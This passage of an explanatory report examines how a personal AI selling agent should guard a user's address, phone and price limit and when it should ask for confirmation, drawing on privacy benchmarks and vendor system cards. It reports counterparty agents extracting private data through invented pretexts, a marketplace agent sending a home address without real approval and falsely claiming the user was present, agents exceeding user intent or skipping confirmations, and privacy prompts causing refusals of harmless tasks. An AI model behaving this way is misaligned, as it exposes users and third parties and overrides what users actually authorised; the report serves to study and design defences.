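| Neighbourhood | Anyone who sees the listing | Listing | No, if the user chose the wording |
| Exact address | One buyer, whom the user has approved | Shortly before handover | Yes, every time |
| Phone number | The same buyer, if the marketplace chat isn't enough | After acceptance | Yes |
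| Calendar | Nobody; buyers get a few free times instead | Offer | No for times the user has already released, otherwise yes |
| Payment details | The payment service; the buyer gets only what he needs in order to pay | Payment | Yes |
| Reservation price | Nobody | Never | The agent may not ask; the user can reveal it herself |
| Reasons for selling | Buyers who ask | Enquiry | No, if the user wrote the answer |

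A phone number needs protection even though it seems less sensitive than an address, because the other party can still use it after the deal. The marketplace's own chat usually makes sharing it unnecessary. The calendar row is strict because a calendar also shows when the home is empty and whom the user is seeing. A buyer only needs to know when the user is available, such as "Tuesday after six or Saturday morning".

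The agent should keep a seller's reasons for selling private, except when the reason is a defect in the item. If she is selling a keyboard because she is moving on Friday, that is her own business, and sharing it would weaken her bargaining position. But the agent should tell every buyer if the space bar sticks, even if that isn't why she is selling.

Following the table takes less of the user's attention than it might seem to, because the agent can put the address, phone number and pickup time into one confirmation. A cash sale might need only that one. The strictness of the limits reflects a judgement about ordinary private sales. Someone who sells from a shop would loosen most of them, since the shop's address is already public.

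### Releasing a location in stages

Suppose the user is selling a bicycle. The listing gives only the district, which is enough for buyers to decide whether the trip is worth it.

People may then ask the agent whether the home is near the station, whether there is parking, and which end of the high street it is on. Each true answer narrows the area. If the district has 8,000 homes, perhaps 900 are within five minutes of the station, and only 60 of those are in a building with a concierge. An agent that answers every question can reveal the building without naming the street. It should have one fixed description of the location and give it to everyone, whatever they ask.

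Once the two sides have agreed a price and the user has approved the buyer and the time, the agent names a public meeting place, such as the library entrance, from a short list the user wrote earlier. For a bicycle this can be the last stage, because the buyer can inspect and test-ride it without learning where the seller lives.

A wardrobe is different, because the buyer has to come to the home. The agent asks the user to confirm that this buyer may have the address, then sends the street and number on the day of the visit, perhaps an hour beforehand. The buyer can get the flat number when he reaches the building, or the user can go down and meet him. If the user never answers the request, the agent sends nothing, and the buyer still knows only the district.

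Staging takes more messages, and some buyers will distrust a seller who won't say where she lives and go elsewhere. It also requires the user to take the bicycle to the library, which doesn't work for someone who has trouble leaving the house. For that user, the agent can skip the public place and put more weight on approving the buyer.

An agent should be given general descriptions of private facts in advance, because models are poor at producing them on the spot. *ConVerse* (Gomaa, Salem and Abdelnabi, 2025) tested assistants against a service provider's agent that tried to extract private details. For facts that the provider partly needed, the researchers wrote an acceptable general version. A home buyer's assistant, for example, could say that the family needs room for guests, but not that Lisa's parents visit every month from Vancouver. Claude Sonnet 4 gave away the specific version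 in 91% of attempts in the property tests and 94% in the insurance tests.

### Giving the agent only what the task needs

An agent can't reveal what it doesn't have. AirGapAgent, the design that Bagdasarian and colleagues propose, uses this fact by splitting the work between two models. Applied to a sale, it works as follows:

1. The user states the task, such as "sell my keyboard, pickup in person", before any buyer has written.
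2. A language model called the minimizer goes through the user's data field by field and decides which fields the task needs. It never sees a buyer's message.
3. A second model talks to the buyers, using only the fields that the minimizer passed on.
4. If a buyer asks for anything else, the request goes to the user, who can approve that one item.

A buyer can still fool the second model, but he can get only the data it holds. Bagdasarian and colleagues tested this with 20 fictional people, each with 26 fields of data, in situations such as booking a restaurant table. An ordinary agent running on Google's Gemini Ultra, with the whole profile in its prompt, protected 94% of the data it should have kept private when the other side simply asked. When the question came with an invented emergency, the ordinary agent protected 45% and the split design protected 97%. In one example, the restaurant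 claimed that aliens had invaded and would attack unless the agent revealed the user's age. A dishonest buyer would more likely use an ordinary pretext, such as "I'm outside and my phone's about to die, which number is it?"

The paper describes the drop in completed tasks as small. But the test was fairly easy, with tidy data and one question per conversation, and it counted an invented answer as successful protection. In a local sale, an invented address would protect the seller's privacy but could send the buyer to someone else's home.

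The minimizer checks whether the task needs a piece of data, but not when. A pickup from the user's home needs the address, so the second model would have it from the first enquiry, and this design alone might well not have prevented the disclosure in Toronto. It would work better if the model got only the data needed at each stage. At the enquiry stage, the model would have the user's first name and district, and facts about the item. It would get the address only after the user confirmed the pickup, so no buyer could talk it into giving the address out sooner.

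*GapLeak* (2026) points out that designs like this limit which data an agent is authorized to use, but often leave more sensitive sources within its reach. An agent that is missing a fact tends to search those sources without authorization, and a manipulated website can then get it to disclose what it has found. In a sale, for example, a buyer might ask for proof of purchase, and the agent might search the user's email and forward the receipt with her home address at the top. Instructing agents to use as little access as possible only partly reduced the leaks in *GapLeak*, and the agents completed fewer tasks. It is safer to keep the mailbox out of the selling agent's reach and let the user send a cropped photo of the receipt herself.

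### Prompts and filters

Much of the information an agent needs is mixed with information it shouldn't share. A chat between two partners selling a bicycle may include its condition, the price they want and one partner's medical appointment. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) tested how agents handle such material, using 246 tasks on working copies of a discussion forum, an online shop and GitLab, a site where programmers work on code. Each task came with a chat, an email or notes containing both facts the agent needed and sensitive ones it didn't, and nobody tried to trick the agent.

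Before any defence was added, the share of tasks in which agents leaked personal data ranged from about 10% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 46% for GPT-4o-mini. In one task, an agent asked to post an anonymous request for advice about a couple's son pasted in the couple's chat, which included their names and the wife's employer.

Zharmagambetov and colleagues then tried three defences, one at a time. The first was a prompt that told the agent to use as little of the data as possible, listed kinds of sensitive data, and showed examples of step-by-step reasoning about what to leave out. Another used a language model to strip unnecessary details from the material before the agent saw it. The last had a model check the agent's output for leaks. These are the results for GPT-4o when it could see the pages as well as read them:

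| Defence | Tasks with a leak | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 45.5% |
| Privacy prompt with examples | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| Filter on the input | 14.2% | 42.7% |
| Filter on the output | 14.6% | 41.5% |

The paper calls the two filters unsatisfactory, which seems harsh, since each removed about 60% of the leaks. The prompt removed about three quarters, but agents completed ten fewer tasks out of 246, mostly because they refused to do something harmless, such as commenting on a post. For Claude, the same prompt prevented only eight leaks and also reduced the number of completed tasks by ten, so an agent that is already careful may gain little from further warnings.

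The averages also combine tasks with very different leak rates. Models often leaked data when writing free text, but almost never when adding an item to a wishlist. With the prompt, the number of forum-posting tasks in which at least one model leaked fell from 89 to 18 out of 96. For messages sent through a shop's contact form, it fell only from 22 to 16 out of 42. The prompt may have helped more with forum posts because it included one as an example. Messages to a shop are closer to marketplace chat, so the developer of a selling agent should probably use buyers' questions as the examples.

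An output filter for a sale can be more exact than the one in this test because the user's address and phone number are known strings. Before a message goes out, ordinary software can search it for them and for common variants, such as "St" for "Street". A language model then looks for paraphrases, such as "the blue door opposite the school". The filter checks anything found against the disclosure table for the current buyer and stage, then sends the message, blocks it or asks the user. It also has to look at earlier messages, because two hints that are harmless separately can together reveal an address.

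Asking a model whether it would share personal data is a poor substitute for watching what it does, because its answers can make it look more or less careful than it is. Early research mostly relied on asking. In 2024, Shao and colleagues went further with PrivacyLens, which tested how agents acted in simulated, text-only settings. AgentDAM, by Zharmagambetov and colleagues, moved the test to working websites. It reports that models always look better when asked than when they act, but its comparison seems to list task-completion scores where the privacy scores belong. According to the privacy scores, GPT-4o protected the data 92% of the time when asked and 64% when acting, while the two Llama models, from Meta, did somewhat better when acting than when asked.

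### When the counterparty keeps asking

AgentDAM had no dishonest counterparties, whereas every counterparty in ConVerse is dishonest. ConVerse's 12 fictional users have inboxes, calendars and financial records, and their assistants plan a trip, buy a home or choose insurance by talking to the provider's agent. In 611 attacks, the provider's agent asks for private information and gives a plausible reason, often after two or three turns of useful conversation and with phrases like "standard protocol". *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (2025), which reuses the test, explains that the provider's agent drops a request after a few turns if the assistant resists.

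In the travel tests, GPT-5 revealed the private detail in 89% of attacks, Grok 3 in 68%, Claude Sonnet 4 in 56% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28%. Gomaa and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more. Gemini 2.5 Flash also completed less of its plans, 83% compared with 97% for GPT-5. But Claude Sonnet 4 completed 95% with far fewer leaks than GPT-5, and Grok 3 completed 99%, so an assistant can evidently plan a holiday without telling the travel agent everything.

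Claude Sonnet 4 also revealed details irrelevant to the task in 58% of attacks that requested them in insurance and 72% in property. Across models, attacks on privacy succeeded about twice as often as attempts to get the assistant to take a harmful action or accept a bad option (64% versus 33%).

These rates are for determined attackers, and most people buying a used keyboard aren't trying to extract personal data. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Still, a stranger who wants an address can keep asking for free until the agent reveals it.

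### Memory and training

A personal agent that remembers its user across many tasks has more to leak. CIMemories (Mireshghallah et al., 2025) is a test that gives a model a memory full of facts about a fictional person and then a task, such as applying for a bank loan or writing to a landlord. According to *Privacy Collapse* (2026), each pairing of a fact and a task has a label for whether sharing is appropriate. Medical history, for instance, doesn't belong in a loan application. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many labels are missing from the released data, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

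Developers can also train a model to judge whether a disclosure fits its context, so that the judgement doesn't depend on a prompt. But *Privacy Collapse* found that fine-tuning a model to be more helpful, with no bad intent, can make it worse at this. In the paper's example, a model brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application. A company that trains its selling agent to be as obliging as possible to buyers could plausibly get the same result, so it should repeat its privacy tests after every round of training.

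### Keeping the reservation price secret

An agent that reveals its user's price limit can cost them money on every deal. Suppose a user will pay up to $200 for a bicycle and the seller would take $130. If neither knows the other's limit, they might settle near the middle, at $165. A seller who learns the user's limit has good reason to hold out for $200, so the disclosure could cost the user $35.

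Agents revealed their users' budgets in both the tests by Zhu and colleagues and Anthropic's Project Deal. ConVerse covers financial data more generally. When a provider's agent tried to obtain this data, Claude Sonnet 4 disclosed it in 66% of attempts in the insurance tests and 88% in the property tests. One fictional couple's emails contain both salaries, their savings and a parent's contribution to the closing costs. A seller could use those figures to estimate what the couple can afford, even if nobody mentions a limit.

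Bargaining information includes more than the reservation price. A seller's moving date shows how long she can hold out, and the absence of other offers shows how badly she needs this one. The way an agent responds can also reveal its limit. If a buyer's agent replies at once to every offer up to $150 but says "let me check with her" at $155, the seller learns where its authority ends. The agent would hide that threshold by sometimes pausing at lower prices too, with the same neutral wording.

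A filter is poorly suited to protecting the user's price limit. It can block every message that contains the user's street, but blocking every message that contains "200" could also block a legitimate final offer of $200. The filter would have to distinguish "I can offer $200" from "she can go up to $200", which mean nearly the same thing to a seller. This is another reason to keep the real limit in the policy check, where the model can't access it.

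An agent can keep its user's budget or lowest price private without lying, for example by saying "I'd rather not discuss her budget." But two agents that both withhold this information can miss a deal that would have suited both users. A user who wants a quick sale may reasonably tell the buyer her lowest price. She should decide whether to use that as a bargaining move, and her agent shouldn't accidentally reveal the price while being friendly.

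### Other people in the user's messages

An agent that reads its user's inbox also reads what friends and family wrote there, Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times story about Robb. Those friends and family never agreed to that, and most won't know. Some users may not know how much their agents read either. The story also mentions Jason Aten, an Inc. magazine columnist, who reported that Muse watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, though he hadn't given it access. Meta says the feature works only if the user switches on two separate settings. Withdrawing access later doesn't fully solve the problem, because the agent has already seen the data.

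In AgentDAM, one agent asked to report a software bug included in its report the names of the user's colleagues from a previous job. Another agent, approving some code, mentioned in its comment that a colleague, Rachel, would soon be away. The user was entitled to hold the information in both cases, but the agents had no reason to publish it.

In a sale, the agent can use what it knows about other people to plan, but it shouldn't mention them in what it writes. If the user is selling a wardrobe and their partner works nights, the agent can avoid morning pickups without explaining why. If the partner is going to hand over the wardrobe, the partner should agree before the agent gives the buyer the partner's name or a pickup time, because the user's approval doesn't cover that.

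The agent should protect buyers' personal data too. By the end of a busy listing, it may hold a dozen strangers' names, phone numbers and planned visit times. It shouldn't tell one buyer that a man called Dev from two streets away is coming at eight, even to hurry her along. It can hurry her just as well by saying "Someone else is coming at eight", provided that's true. After the sale, the agent has little reason to keep the details of people who bought nothing.

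### What the UK regulator expects

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) puts the main duties on the companies that build and run agents. UK data protection law limits the use of personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. In the *Data protection and privacy risks* section of its report on agents, the ICO tells organisations not to give an agent access to information just because it might be useful later. It suggests choosing the agent's tools and databases carefully and having the agent ask permission when it needs personal data. The ICO says in *Next steps* that the report reflects early thinking and isn't formal guidance.

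The ICO became more specific in October 2026, when it opened a call for evidence on agents and set out its current expectations. According to The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO holds that an agent's ability to find a new use for personal data doesn't make that use compatible with the original purpose. By that reasoning, an agent that has a user's address for deliveries isn't automatically allowed to give it to buyers who are collecting an item. A user's instruction also doesn't provide a legal basis for everything the agent does. That seems especially important for the friends and buyers whose data the agent handles, since they gave no instruction. The ICO accepts that extra prompts and approval steps add friction, but thinks they may be necessary.

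On the day Muse launched in the UK, William Malcolm, an executive director at the ICO, restated the position that privacy protection should be built in from the start and switched on by default (*Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, 2026). He acknowledged that agents raise new questions about how the law applies, and promised guidance in spring 2027. In its *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026), the ICO added that the wider public, as well as users, must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data. A buyer chatting with somebody's agent probably couldn't do that without knowing that it is an agent.

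None of this settles when an agent may share an address, so developers still have to write something like the disclosure table themselves. Joint advice to users from the ICO and the Competition and Markets Authority is more practical. Users should connect only the accounts they need, look for controls over what the agent remembers, start in the most limited mode, and check whether a permission is for one task or ongoing. A seller who followed this advice would choose one-time permission for marketplace messages and read each reply before it was sent, at least until she had seen how the agent answers a buyer who asks where she lives.

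## What must the user confirm, and how can confirmation stay meaningful?

A listing for a used keyboard can bring in dozens of messages, but the user would object to very few of the agent's replies. Confirmation is meant for those few. If the agent asks about everything, the user will soon approve requests without reading them, so asking too often makes each approval less meaningful.

### When asking is worth the interruption

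Let p be the chance that the user would refuse an action if she looked at it properly, and L the loss if the agent wrongly goes ahead. Without asking, the expected loss is p·L. Asking removes only part of this, because people miss things. If d is the chance that she notices the problem when asked, and c is the cost of interrupting her, the expected cost of asking is c + (1 − d)·p·L. The agent should therefore ask when

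d·p·L > c.

Suppose a buyer wants to collect a keyboard from the user's home tonight, and the user would refuse with a probability of 5% (p = 0.05). A wrong pickup costs her $60 (L = 60), counting the wasted evening, the bad rating and a stranger knowing her address. When asked to confirm, she notices a problem one time in five (d = 0.2), and each interruption costs her $0.50. Asking saves 0.2 × 0.05 × 60 = $0.60 on average, which is more than the interruption costs, so the agent should ask. For a reply that the keyboard is still for sale, p might be 0.01 and L only $2. With the same d, asking saves less than half a cent, and even a user who noticed every problem would save only two cents, so the agent should reply without asking.

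These numbers are illustrative, and the pickup result is close. If p were 0.04 instead of 0.05, asking would save $0.48, and under the formula the agent would go ahead without asking.

The formula is a bad way to decide who comes to somebody's home. Almost all buyers are harmless, but nobody knows the chance of meeting a dangerous one, and no dollar figure for the loss L makes much sense if that happens. The agent should therefore always ask the user before it agrees to a meeting or gives out a home address. L also has to include harm to other people. If the user counts only her own losses, she will leave out the buyer's wasted trip, and her agent will ask too rarely.

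The agent also shouldn't estimate p in the middle of a sale. An agent that has misread its permission will assume the user approves, and will set p near zero when it ought to ask. It is safer for the developer to apply the formula to kinds of action in advance and give the agent a fixed list. OpenAI did something similar for Operator, an agent that used a web browser for its user. According to the *Operator System Card* (2025), the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them. It then required confirmation for actions such as purchases, emails and deleting calendar events, and barred the agent from trading stocks.

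### What people do with approval prompts

The least certain number in the formula is d, and the best evidence on it comes from programmers. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, traditionally asked users to approve commands before running them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts. That rate alone proves little, since most of the commands were probably harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, so people evidently do push back when asked about the work as a whole.

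Anthropic also tested whether people catch a bad request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it ran nothing dangerous. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six that auto mode missed, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%.

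With the other pickup numbers unchanged, asking saves $0.51 when d is 0.17, $0.41 when it is 0.136, and $0.15 when it is 0.05. If asking costs fifty cents, it is barely worthwhile even for a fresh user. An agent that followed the formula literally would stop asking people who have stopped reading, which would be perverse for a home visit. It can instead ask less often about trivial things, write a clearer prompt, or reduce L by proposing to meet at the library.

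The results probably don't carry over directly to marketplace sales. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose, and a command is harder to judge than a message that a stranger is coming at eight. Anthropic was also using the data to justify a change to its own product. The drop from 17% to 5% is more useful than either number, because it suggests that each unnecessary prompt makes the next one less likely to work.

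Many users turn the prompts off. By June 2026, 62% of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users had written rules that allowed some commands in advance. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs like Python, which can run practically anything, though they may have thought they were approving only one tool.

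The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions. More experienced users gave it more autonomy. They may have grown tired of confirming actions, or they may have reasonably trusted a tool that had worked well for them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt didn't tell the user what the action would do. Some reports fall into both groups. One prompt asked to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but could contain any code. Because these are all reports of failures, they don't show how often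 automatic approval goes wrong, but they do suggest that a prompt should describe the effect of an action. In a marketplace, a prompt that only asks "Send message to buyer?" has the same problem as the setup.py prompt, because the message could say anything.

Other software has the same problems. In 2012, Felt and colleagues studied the permission screens that Android phones then showed before installing an app. Only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions during installation, and only 3% of the 308 people in their online survey answered all three comprehension questions correctly. Google later had apps ask for permission when they first needed the data, and then added an option to allow access only once. Both changes are good models for a selling agent, which should ask about a pickup when there is one, not during setup.

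*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which interviewed and surveyed software practitioners, also suggests that users want to judge more than whether an action is allowed. The practitioners cared whether an action matched what they had wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. How closely they watched the agent depended partly on how much time they had and how tired they were. The paper recommends separating what an agent may do from what the user asked for, and keeping the limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

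Short experiments can easily make people look more careful than they are. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervise an assistant through one simulated day. Some approve each action, some let the assistant ask when it is unsure, and some write standing rules first. This is the right comparison for a marketplace agent too, but the experiment has only 18 actions in about 15 minutes, so it ends well before the 50 prompts after which Anthropic's testers caught so little. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked participants about their privacy concerns before asking for permission decisions, so that their decisions would reflect those concerns. That makes sense for training an assistant to decide on their behalf, but it doesn't measure what they would approve on a phone when distracted,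 such as during dinner.

### Do agents ask when they should?

An agent may also fail to ask for confirmation when it should. OpenAI has published the most figures on this, beginning with those for its Operator agent in January 2025. Before adding safeguards, it gave the agent 100 typical tasks, such as making purchases and managing email, and found 13 errors. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes. The other five included an email to the wrong person, the wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication on the wrong date. OpenAI then trained the agent to ask for confirmation first. On 607 test tasks in 20 categories of risky action, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

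OpenAI says that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. If the agent asks for confirmation 92% of the time, users would have to catch almost 98% of the mistakes it shows them to reduce the risk that much. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%. A wrong email address is easier to spot than a dangerous command, but OpenAI's figure seems to be based on the assumption that users will notice a mistake whenever they are asked to confirm it.

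Later results are better for the actions that OpenAI considers critical. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the agent asked for confirmation before every financial transaction in the test and before 99.9% of high-stakes messages, but its overall confirmation rate was 91.0%. OpenAI says the 91.0% figure is too low because of flaws in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) give scores for newer models that control a computer. Sol is the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models.

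| System | Date | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | Broadest category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | January 2025 | not given | not given | 92% |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | 100% | 99.9% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 100% | 98% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 98% | 99% | 93% |

The figures in the last column aren't strictly comparable, because the first two cover all the actions in a test and the later two cover what OpenAI calls "general confirmation". Still, they have hardly changed in 18 months. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was also somewhat more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, although OpenAI says this remained rare. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to make unauthorized transactions, but gives no rate.

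A score of 93% is low for an agent that handles a whole sale. If five actions need confirmation and the agent has a 93% chance of asking each time, it will miss at least one in about 30% of sales, assuming the misses are independent. At 99%, this falls to about 5%. Which rate applies to a pickup message like "come by at eight, here's the address" depends on whether the model classifies it as high-stakes. Muse apparently did not, and OpenAI's tests don't cover Muse.

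Marketplace chat also makes it hard to decide when the agent should ask for confirmation. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, quotes instructions to Operator that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had obtained. They told the agent to ask before the final step of any task with effects outside the system, including appointments and messages, but not before intermediate steps like adding an item to a cart. The final step is obvious in an online shop, where a button places the order, but in a chat every message reaches another person, and a reply as short as "sure" may commit the user. The developer therefore has to define the final step by what a message does, such as accepting an offer, agreeing to a time or place, or disclosing protected data.

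An agent that asks for confirmation every time would score 100% on a test that counts only missed confirmations, so developers also need to measure unnecessary ones. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card includes a check for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations". A selling agent needs both tests, because a user who is asked about every enquiry might learn to ignore the prompt to confirm a pickup.

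### Confirming a time and place

Suppose the user is selling a wardrobe, which a buyer has to collect from her flat. The agent should settle all the details with the buyer before asking, so that the user gets one complete proposal. The prompt should look something like this:

| Detail | What the user sees |
|---|---|
| Item | Pine wardrobe with mirror |
| Net price | $90 in cash, no fees; your floor is $80 |
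| Counterparty | Priya, member since 2019, 14 ratings |
| Exact place | Your home, 12 Mill Road, flat 3 |
| Time window | Tuesday, 7:00 to 7:30 pm |
| What she will learn | Street and number on Tuesday, after you confirm again; flat number when she arrives; not your phone number |

The prompt gives the net price because the user shouldn't have to work it out on her phone. It gives the full address instead of "your home" so she can catch an old address that the agent found somewhere. It includes the disclosure line because approving a sale and approving a disclosure are different decisions, even if she makes both with one tap. She also needs to see how long she has to stay home, because a two-hour window like the Toronto buyer's is a lot to ask of a seller.

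A request to confirm a pickup is closer to the plans that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the time than to the commands they almost always approved. This doesn't prove that the request will work, since plans may have been wrong more often or users may have had stronger opinions about them. But the user can check a pickup against things she already knows, such as whether she will be home on Tuesday.

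The buttons could be "Confirm for Tuesday", "Offer another time" and "Refuse". None should say "Always allow". A developer could also show three free time windows with none selected, so that the user can't approve without choosing one. This would take her a few more seconds, but it would make an absent-minded tap less likely to commit her to anything.

**Silence counts as refusal.** If the user doesn't answer, the agent doesn't agree to the pickup or give out the address. Operator's watch mode was similar. It paused the agent on sensitive sites, such as email, when the user became inactive or left the page. A personal agent is meant to work while its user is away, so it can pause only the pickup and keep answering questions about the wardrobe. The buyer may still go elsewhere while the user is in a meeting. If she would rather be interrupted than lose the sale, she can ask for a phone call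 instead of a notification.

**Requests and approvals expire.** Suppose the agent asks the user at 2 pm on Monday to confirm a Tuesday pickup, and tells Priya she'll have an answer by 8 pm. If the user taps "Confirm" at 11 pm, the agent should check that Priya can still come before treating the pickup as agreed. The approval ends when the pickup window closes. If Priya doesn't come on Tuesday, the agent needs a new approval to invite her for Wednesday.

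**Any change to the approved terms needs a fresh confirmation, even one that seems to help the user.** If Priya offers $100 to come at ten at night instead, the user may prefer the original time to the extra $10. If Priya's brother will collect the wardrobe, the user needs to confirm that too, because she approved Priya. The new prompt should put the changed line first and show the old value next to the new one, or the user will assume she has seen the prompt before. If Priya says she'll arrive at 7:10, no new confirmation is needed, because that is within the approved window.

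Letting a language model decide whether an old approval covers a new situation is risky. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a test of an automated check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check let through 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted the action as approved, for example because the user had approved something similar earlier. For a pickup, ordinary software can compare the item, price, person, place and time with the approved values and ask the user again if any differ, without having to interpret what she meant.

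**The agent checks again shortly before the meeting,** because the user may have forgotten or been held up at work. Priya's drive takes half an hour, so she will leave at about 6:30. At 5:45 the agent asks the user, "Priya is due at 7. Will you be home, and may she have your address now?" If the user says no, or hasn't answered by 6:15, the agent calls off the visit before Priya leaves. The deadline has to depend on the buyer's travel time, because a check at 6:50 would come after Priya had set off.

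The second prompt costs another fifty cents on the earlier figures, but the user can answer it without studying the details. If d is 0.9, the chance that she can't make it is 5%, and a wasted trip costs $20, the check saves $0.90 on average. These numbers are also invented. For a parcel that a courier collects from a locker, L is close to zero and the check isn't worth making.

### One-time, per-deal and standing permissions

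A per-deal permission falls between a one-time and a standing permission. It covers one item, within stated limits, until the item sells or the listing ends. For the wardrobe, the user might say: "Answer questions about it and make offers of $80 or more until Sunday, but ask me about any pickup." The sale might involve forty replies to enquiries, three counteroffers and one pickup, which the agent would check with the user first.

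| Permission | What the user has approved | Prompts in this sale | Cost at $0.50 each | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time | Nothing until she sees it | 45 | $22.50 | She stops reading |
| Per-deal | Replies and offers for this wardrobe, within her limits | 2 | $1.00 | She has to set the limits first |
| Standing | All marketplace messages, indefinitely | 0 | $0 | It covers sales and buyers she hasn't thought about |

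With one-time permissions, the pickup would be the 44th prompt of the sale, even though they sound like the most careful option. By then, the user would be much like Anthropic's tired testers, and the interruptions would have cost her the equivalent of a quarter of the wardrobe's price. With per-deal permission, she would answer only two questions, both about the part of the sale she can't undo.

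Axios reports that users can limit the permissions of Meta's Muse to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta says they can let Muse read their email without letting it send any, and can change or withdraw access whenever they want. But Muse's setup prompt reportedly offered Robb nothing between one-time and permanent permission. Narrower permissions don't help much if users don't see them when deciding what to allow.

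The wording is also part of the problem, because a button labelled "Always allow messages" makes Robb's misunderstanding easy. The prompt could instead list what the agent would be able to do, with an example of each: answer questions ("Yes, it has a French layout"), propose prices ("I can do $90") and arrange visits ("Come to 12 Mill Road at 7"). Each would have its own switch, and the one for visits would have no "always" setting.

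Anthropic has built a restriction of this sort into Claude Code. When auto mode is on, it suspends user rules broad enough to let any code run but keeps narrower ones, such as permission to run a code-formatting tool. A selling agent could limit broad permissions in the same way. It could apply "always allow messages" to answers about the item but still ask before accepting an offer below the user's minimum price, sharing an address or arranging a visit.

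Standing permission is still useful for someone who sells often. It should expire, perhaps after thirty days, and the agent should occasionally tell the user what it has done with that permission. A monthly note such as "I answered 212 questions and made 14 offers" is easier to judge than 226 prompts, but it should replace them only for actions where the user could tolerate a mistake.

### Fewer prompts or more

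Anthropic has gone furthest in reducing approval prompts. It made auto mode the default for several Claude Code plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same for most of its apps on those plans. In auto mode, an automated check allows safe actions and blocks risky ones, and Claude looks for another way to do what was blocked. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

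Besides the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic supports this with real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share data, another model graded them, and people who choose manual approval may be doing different work. Still, it gives no sign that more prompts made people safer. Meta's executives also told Axios that users who must approve every small action end up approving by reflex.

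An automated check works best when the system can recognize harm without knowing much about the user. For example, deleting a production database is bad for nearly any company. But whether a buyer may come on Tuesday evening depends on whether the user's sister is visiting, how she feels about strangers that week, and other things that may not be written down anywhere. No classifier could work these out from a chat about a wardrobe. This is the best argument for keeping some confirmation prompts, and it applies far more to meetings than to prices, which a program can check against a floor.

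Anthropic says that auto mode is no replacement for careful review of high-stakes infrastructure, and that someone who actually checks every action may be worse off with it. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer, Kai, who uses auto mode for all his own coding because he doesn't want to "sit there and click approve all the time". When Claude reviews other teams' code on his behalf, he switches out of auto mode and reads each review himself, because his colleagues will take the comments as his.

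A marketplace agent does nearly all its work by messaging other people, so Kai's rule would bring back most of the prompts. Few sellers would want a prompt for each of forty questions about a wardrobe. A new user might reasonably approve every message in her first sale, when she doesn't yet know how the agent writes, and then switch to a per-deal permission before the prompts become routine. The agent should keep the pickup prompt even after a hundred good sales, because it can't tell from them whether she wants a visitor tonight.

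## What may the agent say about the user's availability?

When a buyer asks whether Tuesday at seven suits and the user hasn't answered the pickup prompt yet, the agent still has to reply. "Yes, see you then!" keeps the buyer interested, but it says the user is available when the agent doesn't know that, and the buyer may cross a city because of it.

### False statements about the user

An agent can claim that the user is present, as Muse did when it told a buyer, "Yep I'm here!" Robb told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times story, that this was "almost like teasing the guy". The buyer was already at the entrance, so he responded to the claim by waiting.

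The agent might tell a buyer that the user is free at a certain time when it only knows that her calendar has a gap. This mistake is easier to correct, provided she sees the message before the buyer sets off.

The agent can also imply that the user has agreed to something, often without saying so directly. "See you at eight," for example, implies that somebody has agreed to be there. According to *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a column in the Cypriot newspaper Politis based on the Guardian's reporting, Muse later told Robb that it had wrongly treated his pickup address and his approval of automatic replies, taken together, as permission to send the address to buyers.

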